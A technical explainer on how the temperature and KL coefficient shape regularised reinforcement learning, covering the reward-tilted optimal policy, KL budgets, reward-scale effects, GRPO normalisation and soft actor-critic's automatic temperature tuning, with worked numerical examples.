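# Choosing and adapting the temperature or KL coefficient in regularised reinforcement learning

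## What the coefficient does

Reinforcement learning trains a system by reward. The system follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with high reward more likely. Plain reinforcement learning aims for the highest expected total reward. Regularised reinforcement learning subtracts a penalty from that total, either because the policy is too predictable or because it moves away from another policy that the designer wants it to stay near. The number that sets the weight of the penalty is called the temperature in the first case and the KL coefficient in the second.

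The penalty on predictability is common in robotics and simulated control, while the penalty on movement is common in language model training. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length overview, describes two ways of treating a language model as a policy. Each token (a word or piece of a word) can be an action, with the text so far as the state, or the whole response can be a single action in answer to a prompt. The reward usually comes from one of two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the answers, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running tests on code.

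Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) recur in this work. PPO keeps each update small by clipping the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities. GRPO is a variant of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt instead of using a learned value estimate.

### Two penalties, one objective

Entropy measures how spread out a policy's choices are. For a policy π over actions a,

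H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A policy that always takes the same action has zero entropy, and a policy that chooses uniformly among n actions has the maximum, log n.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares the policy with a reference policy π₀, which for a language model is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

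KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts weight on actions that π₀ rarely takes. The order of the two policies matters because the divergence is averaged over the actions of π, the policy in training. It therefore increases fairly little when π neglects an action the reference often takes, but a lot when π takes up an action the reference almost never takes.

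For a single decision with reward r(a), and with E for the expectation under π, the two regularised objectives are:

Entropy-regularised: maximise E r(a) + α H(π)

KL-regularised: maximise E r(a) − β KL(π‖π₀)

The temperature α and the KL coefficient β are both measured in reward per nat, because each converts a quantity in nats into a term that can be added to reward.

The entropy version is a special case of the KL version. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the identity that links them:

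−KL(π‖π₀) = H(π) + Σ π(a) log π₀(a)

If the reference policy π₀ is uniform over n actions, log π₀(a) equals −log n for every action, so −KL(π‖π₀) equals H(π) − log n. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, so a KL penalty toward a uniform reference and an entropy bonus with the same coefficient give the same optimal policy. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) uses the KL form throughout because it is slightly more general.

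When the reference is not uniform, the KL penalty also favours actions to which the reference assigns high probability. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) explains that a uniform reference encourages exploration in every state, while a non-uniform one discourages it in states where the reference concentrates its probability on a few actions. The non-uniform reference is usually more sensible for a language model, because most tokens in the vocabulary would be nonsense at any given point.

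In problems with more than one step, the penalty applies at every step, so an action's value must include later penalties. The soft Q-value of an action is the immediate reward plus the expected discounted sum of later rewards minus later penalties. (With an entropy bonus, later bonuses are added instead.) *Soft Q(λ)* (2026), which restates the standard theory, notes that the best policy here is random, whereas without the penalty it takes the action with the highest value. The one-step results below also hold for longer problems if the optimal soft Q-value replaces r(a).

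### The optimal policy

The KL-regularised objective has an exact solution. Take as a candidate the policy

π⋆(a) = π₀(a) exp( r(a)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(a) exp( r(a)/β )

Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(a) = β log( π⋆(a) / π₀(a) ) + β log Z

Now put this expression for r(a) into the objective. The terms in π₀ cancel, and for any policy π what remains is

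E r(a) − β KL(π‖π₀) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π⋆)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π⋆. So π⋆ is the unique optimum, and every other policy falls short of it by exactly β times its KL divergence from π⋆. Schulman and colleagues derive the same identity in reverse, starting with the divergence between π and π⋆.

The optimal policy's probability for each action is the reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then renormalised. Lambert calls the result the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10* of a course on RLHF. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. In this interpretation, β determines how strong the evidence is.

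In a small example with three actions, the reference policy has probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The worst action is therefore the most likely and the best is the least likely, and the expected reward is 0.40. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives weights of 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74. Dividing these by their sum, 1.98, gives a new policy with probabilities 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37. The table shows the results of the same calculation for other coefficients.

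| KL coefficient β | Optimal policy | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.54, 0.25, 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.35, 0.27, 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.09, 0.19, 0.71 | 1.62 | 1.21 | 0.78 |
| approaching 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 0 |

As β grows, exp(reward/β) approaches 1 for every action and the optimal policy approaches the reference. As β shrinks toward zero, the probability concentrates on the action with the highest reward or, if several tie, is split among them in their reference proportions. Those proportions are equal in the entropy-regularised case. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that, in this limit, the policy approaches a uniform choice among the best actions and the value equations become those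 of ordinary reinforcement learning.

Between the extremes, the comparison of any two actions has a simple form. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write it as a ratio in which Z cancels:

log( π⋆(a) / π⋆(b) ) = log( π₀(a) / π₀(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β

The coefficient therefore determines how much extra reward an action needs to outweigh a lower probability under the reference policy. In the three-action example, the third action is one-seventh as likely as the first under the reference and earns 2 more. The two become equally likely under the optimal policy at β = 2 / log 7, or about 1.03. The optimal policy favours the first action above that value and the third below it. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a simulation with two high-reward regions. The formula predicted a switch at a coefficient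 of about 0.132, and the trained policy's preference changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

Because the reward difference is divided by the coefficient inside an exponential, small coefficients have drastic effects. GX-Chen and colleagues consider β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, and two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. A reward gap of 0.1 then makes the better response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other under the optimal policy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the optimal policy gives non-zero probability to every action the reference allows, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The proof is sound, but it doesn't rule out collapse in practice, because a probability of one in 10⁴³ is effectively zero.

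When two responses earn the same reward, the coefficient β does not affect their relative probability under the optimal policy. This is normal in RLVR, where every correct answer typically scores 1. If the reference policy gives one correct proof fifteen times the probability of another, the optimal policy keeps that ratio at every positive β.

All of this describes the optimum, and a training run may stop well short of it. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that training starts from the reference and rarely runs to convergence, so the policy tends to stay close to the reference even without an explicit penalty. A run with β = 0 may therefore end far from the bottom row of the table.

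### Penalty and budget

A designer can instead maximise expected reward subject to KL(π‖π₀) ≤ Δ, where Δ is a KL budget in nats. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) starts from this constrained problem and shows that its solution belongs to the same family of tilted policies.

The standard way to handle such a limit is to attach a multiplier λ to it and maximise E r(a) − λ( KL(π‖π₀) − Δ ). For a fixed λ, the term λΔ is constant, and dropping it leaves the KL-regularised objective with β = λ, whose solution is the tilted policy. We then find the λ at which that policy's KL divergence equals Δ. In the example, the divergence rises steadily from 0 to 2.30 nats as β falls, so each budget in between corresponds to one coefficient.

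The table can therefore be used to find the KL divergence for a given β, or the β for a given KL budget. For example, β = 1 corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.34 nats. A budget of 0.5 nats, which falls between two rows, corresponds to a β of about 0.83 and an expected reward of 1.17.

In the budget version, β is a dual variable, the multiplier that turns a constraint into a penalty. It equals the marginal gain in expected reward per extra nat of budget. The table is roughly consistent with this. Between the rows for β = 1 and β = 0.5, expected reward rises by 0.60 and KL divergence by 0.88, a rate of 0.69 per nat, which lies between the two coefficients. Each additional nat yields less reward than the last, so choosing β means choosing the marginal reward per nat at which to stop increasing the divergence.

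In the example, a budget above 2.30 nats does not bind, because even the policy that always takes the best action stays within it, so the matching coefficient is zero. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the limit applies to the mix of perspectives in a model's answers and not to the whole policy. It proves that any budget tighter than the divergence of the unconstrained optimum has a penalty with the same unique solution, and that a looser budget needs no penalty.

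With many prompts, the budget can apply to each prompt separately or to the average over prompts. Yang and colleagues set it for each prompt, which in general requires a different coefficient for each. *ARES* (2025), a method for training reasoning models, limits the average, which matches the usual practice of using one β for all prompts. Under a single coefficient, the policy moves further on prompts where moving raises the reward a lot and hardly moves on the others.

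In practice, algorithms find the dual variable by adjusting it during training. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) uses a typical rule, which raises the dual variable when the measured KL divergence exceeds the budget and lowers it when the divergence is below the budget. An exact version would use the divergence of the fully optimised policy at each value of the dual variable, but that policy is not available during training, so the algorithm uses the current policy's divergence. *ARES* uses a moving average of the measured value for the same purpose.

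Even if a penalty and a budget lead to the same policies, the choice of which to fix matters when something else changes, such as the reward. A fixed coefficient keeps the exchange rate between reward and movement constant and lets the movement vary, while a fixed budget does the reverse. Suppose the reward of the third action rises from 2 to 3. With β fixed at 1, the optimal policy moves 0.84 nats from the reference instead of 0.34. With the budget fixed at 0.34 nats, the policy moves no further than before, and the coefficient rises to about 1.5.

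Many designers set the coefficient by hand but judge it by the resulting KL divergence. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes doing this in safety training. It selects β so that the divergence preserves the model's helpfulness reward and keeps the policy's entropy roughly constant. The paper notes that a smaller β typically reduces entropy, but in the three-action example entropy first rises from 0.80 to 1.09 nats as β falls, because the tilt evens out a lopsided reference, and then drops. A KL penalty limits distance from the reference, so it keeps a policy varied only to the extent that the reference was varied.

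### Symbols in the literature

Papers use different letters for the coefficient, and the same letter can mean the coefficient in one paper and its reciprocal in another. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), for example, multiplies the reward by β inside the exponential, so a large β there means a weak penalty.

| Symbol | What it stands for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Weight on entropy | Murphy, on soft actor-critic |
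| α | Weight on KL divergence | *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* |
| α | Reciprocal of the KL coefficient | Yang and colleagues |
| β | KL coefficient | GX-Chen and colleagues |
| β | Reciprocal of the KL coefficient | *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* |
| τ | Weight on KL divergence | Schulman and colleagues |
| λ | KL coefficient | Lambert |
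| λ | Weight on entropy | *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* |
| η | Temperature | Murphy, on control as inference |
| η | Reciprocal of a penalty coefficient | *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* |

From here on, α is the weight on entropy and β is the weight on KL divergence from the reference policy, so a larger value always means stronger regularisation.

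### What should fix the number

Each row of the three-action table is optimal for its own coefficient, and the algebra gives no way to rank the rows. If the rewards 0, 1 and 2 measured exactly what the designer wanted, and training could reliably find the optimum, there would be no reason to choose any row but the bottom one. A positive coefficient makes sense only when one of those conditions fails, for example because the reward is an imperfect measure or because the policy has to keep exploring in order to learn. How large the coefficient should be depends on how badly the condition fails, and neither objective contains that information. The coefficient's value also means little without the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten would change which policy β = 1 selects.

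## Why the coefficient has no meaning apart from the reward scale

Suppose a designer doubles every reward in the three-action example, from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 2 and 4, and leaves β at 1. The tilt now multiplies the reference probabilities by 1, 7.39 and 54.6, and the optimal policy becomes 0.09, 0.19 and 0.71. The original rewards gave the same policy at β = 0.5. Multiplying the original rewards by ten has the same effect as setting β to 0.1, and puts more than 99.9% of the probability on the third action.

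The general rule follows from taking a positive constant c outside the objective:

E[ c r(a) ] − β KL(π‖π₀) = c ( E r(a) − (β/c) KL(π‖π₀) )

If the expected reward R is multiplied by a positive constant c, the objective R − β KL becomes cR − β KL, which equals c(R − (β/c) KL). The c in front doesn't affect which policy is best, so multiplying the reward by c has the same effect as dividing the coefficient β by c. The same is true of the temperature α, and of problems with many steps, because c then multiplies every reward in the total. *Policy Optimization Reinforcement Learning with Entropy Regularization* (Liu, Gu and Liu, 2020) states that the ratio of temperature to reward scale determines how much the system explores.

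In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, the optimal policy doesn't depend on the reward scale. Without a penalty, multiplying every reward by a positive constant c just multiplies the objective by c, so the same policy maximises it. The scale may still affect how well an algorithm learns, since larger rewards produce larger updates.

### Reward scale as the temperature in soft actor-critic

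Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an algorithm for tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling the joints of a robot. It maximises reward plus entropy by training one network, the actor, as the policy and others, the critics, to estimate soft Q-values. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced the algorithm. The paper omits the temperature α from its formulas because scaling the reward by 1/α has the same effect, and it tunes the reward scale for each task instead. The last column below converts these scales into temperatures for the unscaled rewards.

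| Simulated task | Action dimensions | Reward scale | Equivalent temperature α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-v1 | 3 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Walker2d-v1 | 6 | 5 | 0.2 |
| HalfCheetah-v1 | 6 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Ant-v1 | 8 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Humanoid-v1 | 17 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Humanoid (rllab) | 21 | 10 | 0.1 |

The temperatures span a factor of four, and those for the two versions of the humanoid differ by a factor of two. These differences may not come from the rewards alone, since the number of action dimensions also affects entropy. Haarnoja and colleagues used the same learning rate, discount and network size on all six tasks, and found that only the reward scale needed tuning.

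They also varied the reward scale on Ant, a four-legged simulated robot. With small rewards, the policy stayed close to uniform and failed to exploit the reward. With large rewards, it learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and settled on poor behaviour because it no longer explored enough.

The formula for the optimal policy predicts the failure at small reward scales, where the effective temperature is high and the optimal policy is close to uniform, but not the failure at large scales. At a low effective temperature the optimal policy earns nearly the maximum reward, so the failure there occurs because learning stops short of that optimum. The best scale therefore depends on how much exploration the learner needs, and the authors could find it only by trial. Their evaluation also somewhat favours higher temperatures. They test SAC with the policy's mean action instead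 of sampling, so randomness left in the final policy does little to lower the reported scores.

### Why a hand-set temperature goes stale

Tuning the temperature once would be enough if the scale stayed fixed. In a problem with many steps, however, the temperature divides differences in soft Q-values, which change during training. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) point out in a follow-up paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, that the size of the reward depends on the policy as well as the task, and that the policy improves over time. The best entropy therefore shifts within a single run.

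For example, suppose a walking robot earns 1 for every step until it falls, with a discount of 0.99. Early in training it falls within about ten steps whatever it does, so avoiding an immediate fall is worth about 9.6. Once it can walk for a thousand steps, avoiding the same fall is worth about 100. If α has not changed, the effective temperature for that decision has dropped to about a tenth of its earlier value. (This leaves out the later entropy bonuses, which also accumulate.)

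The discount and the horizon matter for the same reason. With discount γ, a lasting gain of 1 per step is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total, which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Raising the discount therefore lowers the effective temperature for decisions with lasting consequences, but not for decisions that affect only the next reward, so no single change to α compensates in both cases.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *GeMPO*, for diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise. Their coefficient weights divergence from the previous policy. They call a fixed value brittle because Q-values drift substantially during training. Like the later version of SAC, their method adjusts the coefficient automatically, but it does so to keep to a KL budget on how unevenly an update weights its sampled actions. The budget is in nats, so it doesn't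 depend on the reward scale, but they still tuned it by task, using 1.5 for Ant, 2.5 for Hopper and 2.0 elsewhere.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding 5 to every reward in the three-action example does not change the resulting policy. Each weight is multiplied by the same factor, exp(5/β), and dividing by the sum removes it. The same holds for episodes of fixed length, where the constant adds the same total for every policy. But if the policy can influence how long an episode lasts, a positive constant favours longer episodes and a negative one favours shorter ones.

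The size of a reward term can change the learned policy even without regularisation. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tested a simulated walker with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 for every step it stayed upright, using TD3, an algorithm with no entropy term. The paper scored all the policies without the bonus, and the one trained with a bonus of 1 did best. With no bonus, a basic gait was too hard to discover, while with a bonus of 5, the algorithm exploited the bonus and neglected the other parts of the reward.

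An entropy bonus can act as such a constant, and its size depends on α. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (2022) shows this with a chain of five positions. The agent loses 0.05 on every step until it reaches the last position, which ends the episode. A uniform policy has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69 nats, so at α = 0.2 the bonus is about 0.14 per step. The agent therefore gains a net 0.09 or so on each step it stays in the chain, and has no reason to finish.

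With α fixed at 0.2, SAC made hardly any progress in nine runs. Two changes solved the problem at the same temperature. One leaves entropy out of the value estimates but keeps it in the policy update, and the other subtracts the running average of the bonus. In a version of the chain with no final state, standard SAC (with a tunable α) did as well as both variants, as the theory predicts. The failure also depends on the reward scale. If the penalty per step were 0.5 instead of 0.05, the same bonus would leave a net loss of 0.36 per step, and the agent would do better to finish.

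The effect also appeared in a less artificial task, where a simulated two-legged robot had to walk forward without falling. During one stretch of training, the robot did the splits and stayed there until time ran out, collecting entropy bonuses.

For continuous actions, entropy can be negative, and the bonus then encourages the agent to end episodes early. A KL penalty is never negative in expectation, so it can only reduce the return from further steps.

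### Normalisation as a choice of coefficient

Many algorithms rescale rewards before using them, so that one set of settings works across tasks. If an algorithm divides the reward by σ and then applies a coefficient β, its objective is

E r/σ − β KL(π‖π₀) = ( E r − βσ KL(π‖π₀) ) / σ

Measured against the original reward, the effective coefficient is βσ. Choosing how to normalise is therefore part of choosing the coefficient.

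The need to account for reward scale is clearest in Atari games, a standard set of tests. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), the highest possible scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in VideoPinball. Earlier work typically clipped each reward to between -1 and 1. This puts the games on similar scales but also changes the task, because a small reward can then count as much as a large one.

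*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced PopArt, which rescales the value network's targets without clipping. It subtracts a learned shift from the targets and divides the result by a learned scale. When the shift or scale changes, PopArt adjusts the network so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. This changes the balance between reward and entropy only if the policy update also uses the normalised values. Otherwise, it affects only how the network learns values.

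Normalising also leaves the coefficient to be chosen. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) normalises returns but still tunes the entropy weight with population-based training, which trains several agents in parallel and copies the settings of the better ones.

A later alternative to PopArt, *Return-based Scaling* (2021), notes that the optimiser Adam already seems to neutralise many differences in scale. Adam scales each parameter's update according to the recent size of its gradients. It can't fix the balance between reward and penalty in a regularised objective, though, because it rescales their combined gradient.

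DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, uses a single entropy weight of 0.0003 across very different domains. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) explains that this works because the algorithm scales returns to roughly between 0 and 1. The algorithm measures the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of returns, smooths it over time, and divides returns by it only if it exceeds 1. In a task where returns span 1,000, the effective entropy weight is therefore 0.3 in the original units. Where they span 0.01, the weight stays at 0.0003 because the returns are not rescaled, whereas dividing by the range would reduce it to 0.000003.

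The exception for small returns is meant to avoid a problem with earlier methods, which usually normalised advantages (how much better actions turned out than expected). When rewards are rare, advantages are mostly estimation noise, and scaling them up can let that noise outweigh the entropy bonus and stall exploration.

In language model training, the reward may combine several scores. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) adds yes-or-no checks against a rubric to the unbounded scores of a reward model. It estimates each component's mean and standard deviation once, then standardises with those fixed values for the rest of training. The paper avoids running statistics because the policy changes quickly early on, which makes them fluctuate and destabilises the objective. In the notation above, a running σ changes βσ even when β is fixed. However, *Quark Medical Alignment* trains with GRPO, which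 in its usual form normalises the combined reward again, so GRPO's division sets the overall scale and the fixed statistics determine only the relative weights of the components.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and gives each one the advantage

A = ( r − group mean ) / group standard deviation

GRPO divides each reward's deviation from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, but it does not divide the KL penalty. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that for large groups this amounts to an effective coefficient of βσ, where β is the KL coefficient and σ is the standard deviation of the reward for a given prompt under the current policy. The effective coefficient therefore differs between prompts and changes as the policy learns.

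With a 0/1 reward and a pass rate of p, the reward's standard deviation σ is √(p(1 − p)). Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, derive that GRPO's reward term follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p instead of p. This multiplies the ordinary reward gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)) but leaves the penalty's gradient unscaled.

The table shows this calculation for several pass rates. Its last column repeats it for groups of eight, averaging over the possible numbers of correct answers.

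| Pass rate | σ | Effective coefficient, large groups | Effective coefficient, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50β | 0.54β |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40β | 0.47β |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22β | 0.40β |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10β | 0.38β |

Relative to the reward, the penalty is weakest on very hard and very easy prompts, since pass rates of 0.05 and 0.95 give the same σ. As training raises a prompt's pass rate from 0.5 to 0.95, the effective coefficient falls by more than half in large groups. The effect is weaker in small groups because many of them contain no correct answer when the pass rate is low. All the advantages in such a group are zero, so only the penalty acts.

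Standardising also changes how far the policy moves on each prompt. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) calculates the divergence between the starting policy and the optimum for a 0/1 reward when β is large. With the raw reward, the divergence is about p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the pass rate, so it is about five times as large at a pass rate of 0.5 as at 0.05. With the standardised reward, it is about 1/(2β²) at every pass rate. A single coefficient therefore no longer moves the policy furthest on the prompts where moving gains the most.

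GRPO's optimum also has a different form from the tilted policy of the previous section. Vojnovic and Yun show that the gradient of GRPO's usual penalty matches that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π₀‖π). For a question with two possible answers and large groups, the better answer then receives a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), provided its probability under the reference policy is above zero. At β = 0.1 this bound is 99%, however small the reference probability is.

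If the KL penalty were included in the reward before normalisation, normalisation would divide the reward and the KL penalty by the same number, but Yao and colleagues argue against this. The penalty would then change the group's mean and standard deviation, and every token in a response would share one penalty.

Another option is to skip dividing by each group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this as the difference between Dr. GRPO and GRPO, while DAPO changes which groups contribute to the update. Without the division, the effective coefficient is β at every pass rate, apart from a small correction for group size. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) compares the usual scheme with one that divides by a standard deviation shared by all prompts. A shared divisor gives every prompt the same effective coefficient, although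 that coefficient can still drift during training.

The available comparisons of accuracy show little difference. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs and standard GRPO reached 0.526, a gap no larger than the spread between runs. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) replaced the group's standard deviation with a running estimate over all questions, and the difference was again within the variation between runs. That experiment used no KL penalty, so it tested the effect of normalisation on how strongly each question counts, but not its effect on the KL coefficient.

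### Tokens and responses

A language model's KL divergence over a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. The reward usually arrives once per response, so it matters whether the penalty uses the sum over tokens or the average.

With a reward between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can gain at most 1 by moving away from the reference policy, so its KL penalty never exceeds 1. If the penalty is β times the sum of the per-token divergences, the divergence of the whole response is at most 1/β nats. At β = 0.1 the limit is 10 nats, which allows an average of 0.1 nats per token in a response of 100 tokens and 0.001 in a response of 10,000. If the penalty is β times the per-token average instead, the limit becomes 10 nats per token, which hardly restricts the policy. For responses of T tokens, a coefficient on the average must be T times larger to have the same effect as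 a coefficient on the sum.

GRPO's original formula divides both the reward term and the KL penalty by the length of the response, so their balance in the gradient is the same as if both were summed over tokens. The division does make each token of a long response count for less. Dr. GRPO replaces the length with a constant, which makes long responses count for more without changing the balance within them. The balance changes if an implementation averages one term over tokens and sums the other, and a value of β copied from such an implementation can be wrong by a factor of the response length.

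Even when the totals match, the penalty can act on different tokens. An early token affects how far later tokens diverge from the reference. Yao and colleagues show that the exact gradient of a summed penalty weights each token by the sum of its own log-ratio and all later ones, whereas GRPO's usual penalty uses only the token's own. If the log-ratios average 0.01 nats over 1,000 tokens, the first token's weight is about 10 nats under the exact gradient and 0.01 under the usual penalty. In their main large-model experiment, adding the later log-ratios increased the share of problems solved within 16 attempts and reduced the policy's drift from the reference.

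A summed penalty also favours shorter responses, since each additional token can increase it. If training still lengthens responses from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens and the divergence per token stays the same, the summed penalty grows tenfold, while the averaged penalty and the maximum reward of 1 don't change.

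## How soft actor-critic tunes its temperature

A fixed temperature α gives entropy a constant weight relative to reward, but the right weight differs between tasks and shifts as Q-values grow during training. In their follow-up paper on SAC, from December 2018, Haarnoja and colleagues let the designer choose a target entropy instead, and the algorithm adjusts α until the policy's average entropy matches it. The target is in nats, so it does not depend on the reward scale. If every reward doubles, the same policy still solves the problem and α doubles.

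SAC is now usually run with automatic temperature tuning, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) notes that modern implementations still train their critics as the December 2018 paper did.

### The constrained problem

Take an episode with steps t = 0 to T, where s is the state, a the action and h the target entropy. The problem is to

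maximise E Σ r(s_t, a_t)

subject to E[ −log π_t(a_t|s_t) ] ≥ h at every step t

The left side of the constraint is the policy's entropy, averaged over the states the policy reaches at step t. The constraint sets only a lower limit on entropy. It needs no upper limit because, when the agent observes the full state, some deterministic policy earns the highest return, so maximising return normally lowers entropy until it reaches the lower limit.

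### Solving backwards in time

At the last step only one reward remains. Attaching a multiplier α_T to the constraint turns the problem into

min over α_T ≥ 0, max over π_T, of E[ r(s_T, a_T) − α_T log π_T(a_T|s_T) ] − α_T h

This problem has the same solution as the constrained one if some policy's entropy exceeds the target, because expected reward is linear in the policy and entropy is concave. As with the KL budget earlier, fixing the multiplier at α_T leaves the regularised objective, which is maximised by the policy proportional to exp(r/α_T).

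The last step is to choose the α_T that minimises the whole expression. The derivative with respect to α_T is the policy's average entropy minus h. (The policy also changes with α_T, but it is already the best one for that α_T, so a small change in it has no first-order effect.) The minimum is therefore at the temperature where average entropy equals h, or at α_T = 0 if entropy stays above h even without a bonus.

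One step earlier, an action also affects what happens at step T, so the soft Q-value takes the place of the reward:

Q(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) = r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + E[ r(s_T, a_T) − α_T log π_T(a_T|s_T) ]

The same argument gives a policy proportional to exp(Q/α_{T−1}) and the same condition for α_{T−1}. Repeating this back to step 0 produces a policy and a temperature for every step. Each temperature is a dual variable, equal to the expected return lost per nat when the entropy required at that step increases slightly.

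For any fixed temperatures, this backward pass finds the exact optimum, as long as the policy can take any form. Finding the temperatures during the same pass is only approximate, because the constraint at step t averages over the states reached at that step, and those depend on earlier policies that the pass has not yet computed. An exact solution would have to adjust all the temperatures together.

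Haarnoja and colleagues then drop the time index, using one policy, one Q-function and one α for every step, and add a discount. With a single α, the algorithm can hold only the average entropy over all steps at the target, so entropy can differ between early and late steps in an episode.

### From the derivation to the algorithm

In each iteration, the agent acts and stores the resulting transition in a replay buffer, which holds up to a million transitions. The algorithm then draws 256 stored transitions and takes one gradient step on each of the two critics, the policy and α.

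Like the KL-budget methods described earlier, SAC adjusts its dual variable without first optimising the policy fully. Haarnoja and colleagues note that a version that takes single steps still converges under convexity assumptions. Neural networks do not satisfy those assumptions, so the evidence for the single-step version is that it worked in their experiments. Their policy is a Gaussian squashed into the allowed range of actions, so it cannot match exp(Q/α) where that function has several separate peaks.

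In the loss for α, as Murphy writes it, the actions come from the current policy but the states come from the replay buffer, and many of those states were collected under earlier policies. The average entropy over the buffer can therefore match the target while the entropy in the states the agent now visits is above or below it.

### One update of the temperature

The loss for α is

J(α) = E[ −α log π(a|s) − α h ]

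The derivative of the temperature loss with respect to the temperature α is the measured entropy minus the target. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has six action dimensions, so the paper's rule of minus one nat per dimension sets the target at −6, which means a narrow distribution. Suppose log π averages 3 over the sampled batch, so the measured entropy is −3. The gradient is then −3 − (−6) = +3, and gradient descent lowers α. At the paper's learning rate of 0.0003, a plain gradient step would take α from 1 to 0.9991. The next policy update then gives entropy slightly less weight, and the distribution narrows. If entropy later fell below the target to −7, the gradient would be −1 and α would rise.

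Plain steps of this kind could push a small α below zero, where the objective would penalise randomness. The same group's companion paper, *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues, 2018), avoids this by learning log α and taking its exponential, which is always positive. Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024) point out in *Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space* that the actual SAC code does the same.

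Learning log α also makes each step change α in proportion to its current value, which helps because the right α may be 0.01 in one task and 100 in another. Adam rescales gradients by their recent size, so while the gradient keeps the same sign, log α moves by about 0.0003 per step, however large the entropy gap is. At that rate, α halves in log 2 / 0.0003, or roughly 2,300 steps.

How far α has to fall depends on how strongly entropy responds to it. Near a smooth peak in the Q-function, the variance of the best Gaussian policy is proportional to α, so entropy falls by half a nat per action dimension for each unit that log α falls. With six dimensions, lowering entropy from −3 to −6 nats requires log α to fall by one unit, which reduces α to 37% of its starting value and takes about 3,300 steps. If Q-values become ten times larger, α has to grow tenfold to compensate, which takes about 7,700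 steps. The temperature can therefore follow gradual changes in the Q-values but lags behind sudden ones. The starting value of α also matters early in training. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* notes that the official code starts at α = 1, whatever the reward scale.

### Why the target applies to an average

Soft actor-critic is meant to explore where the best action is uncertain and to act more predictably where one action is clearly better. A single temperature has this effect because it gives randomness the same weight relative to reward in every state.

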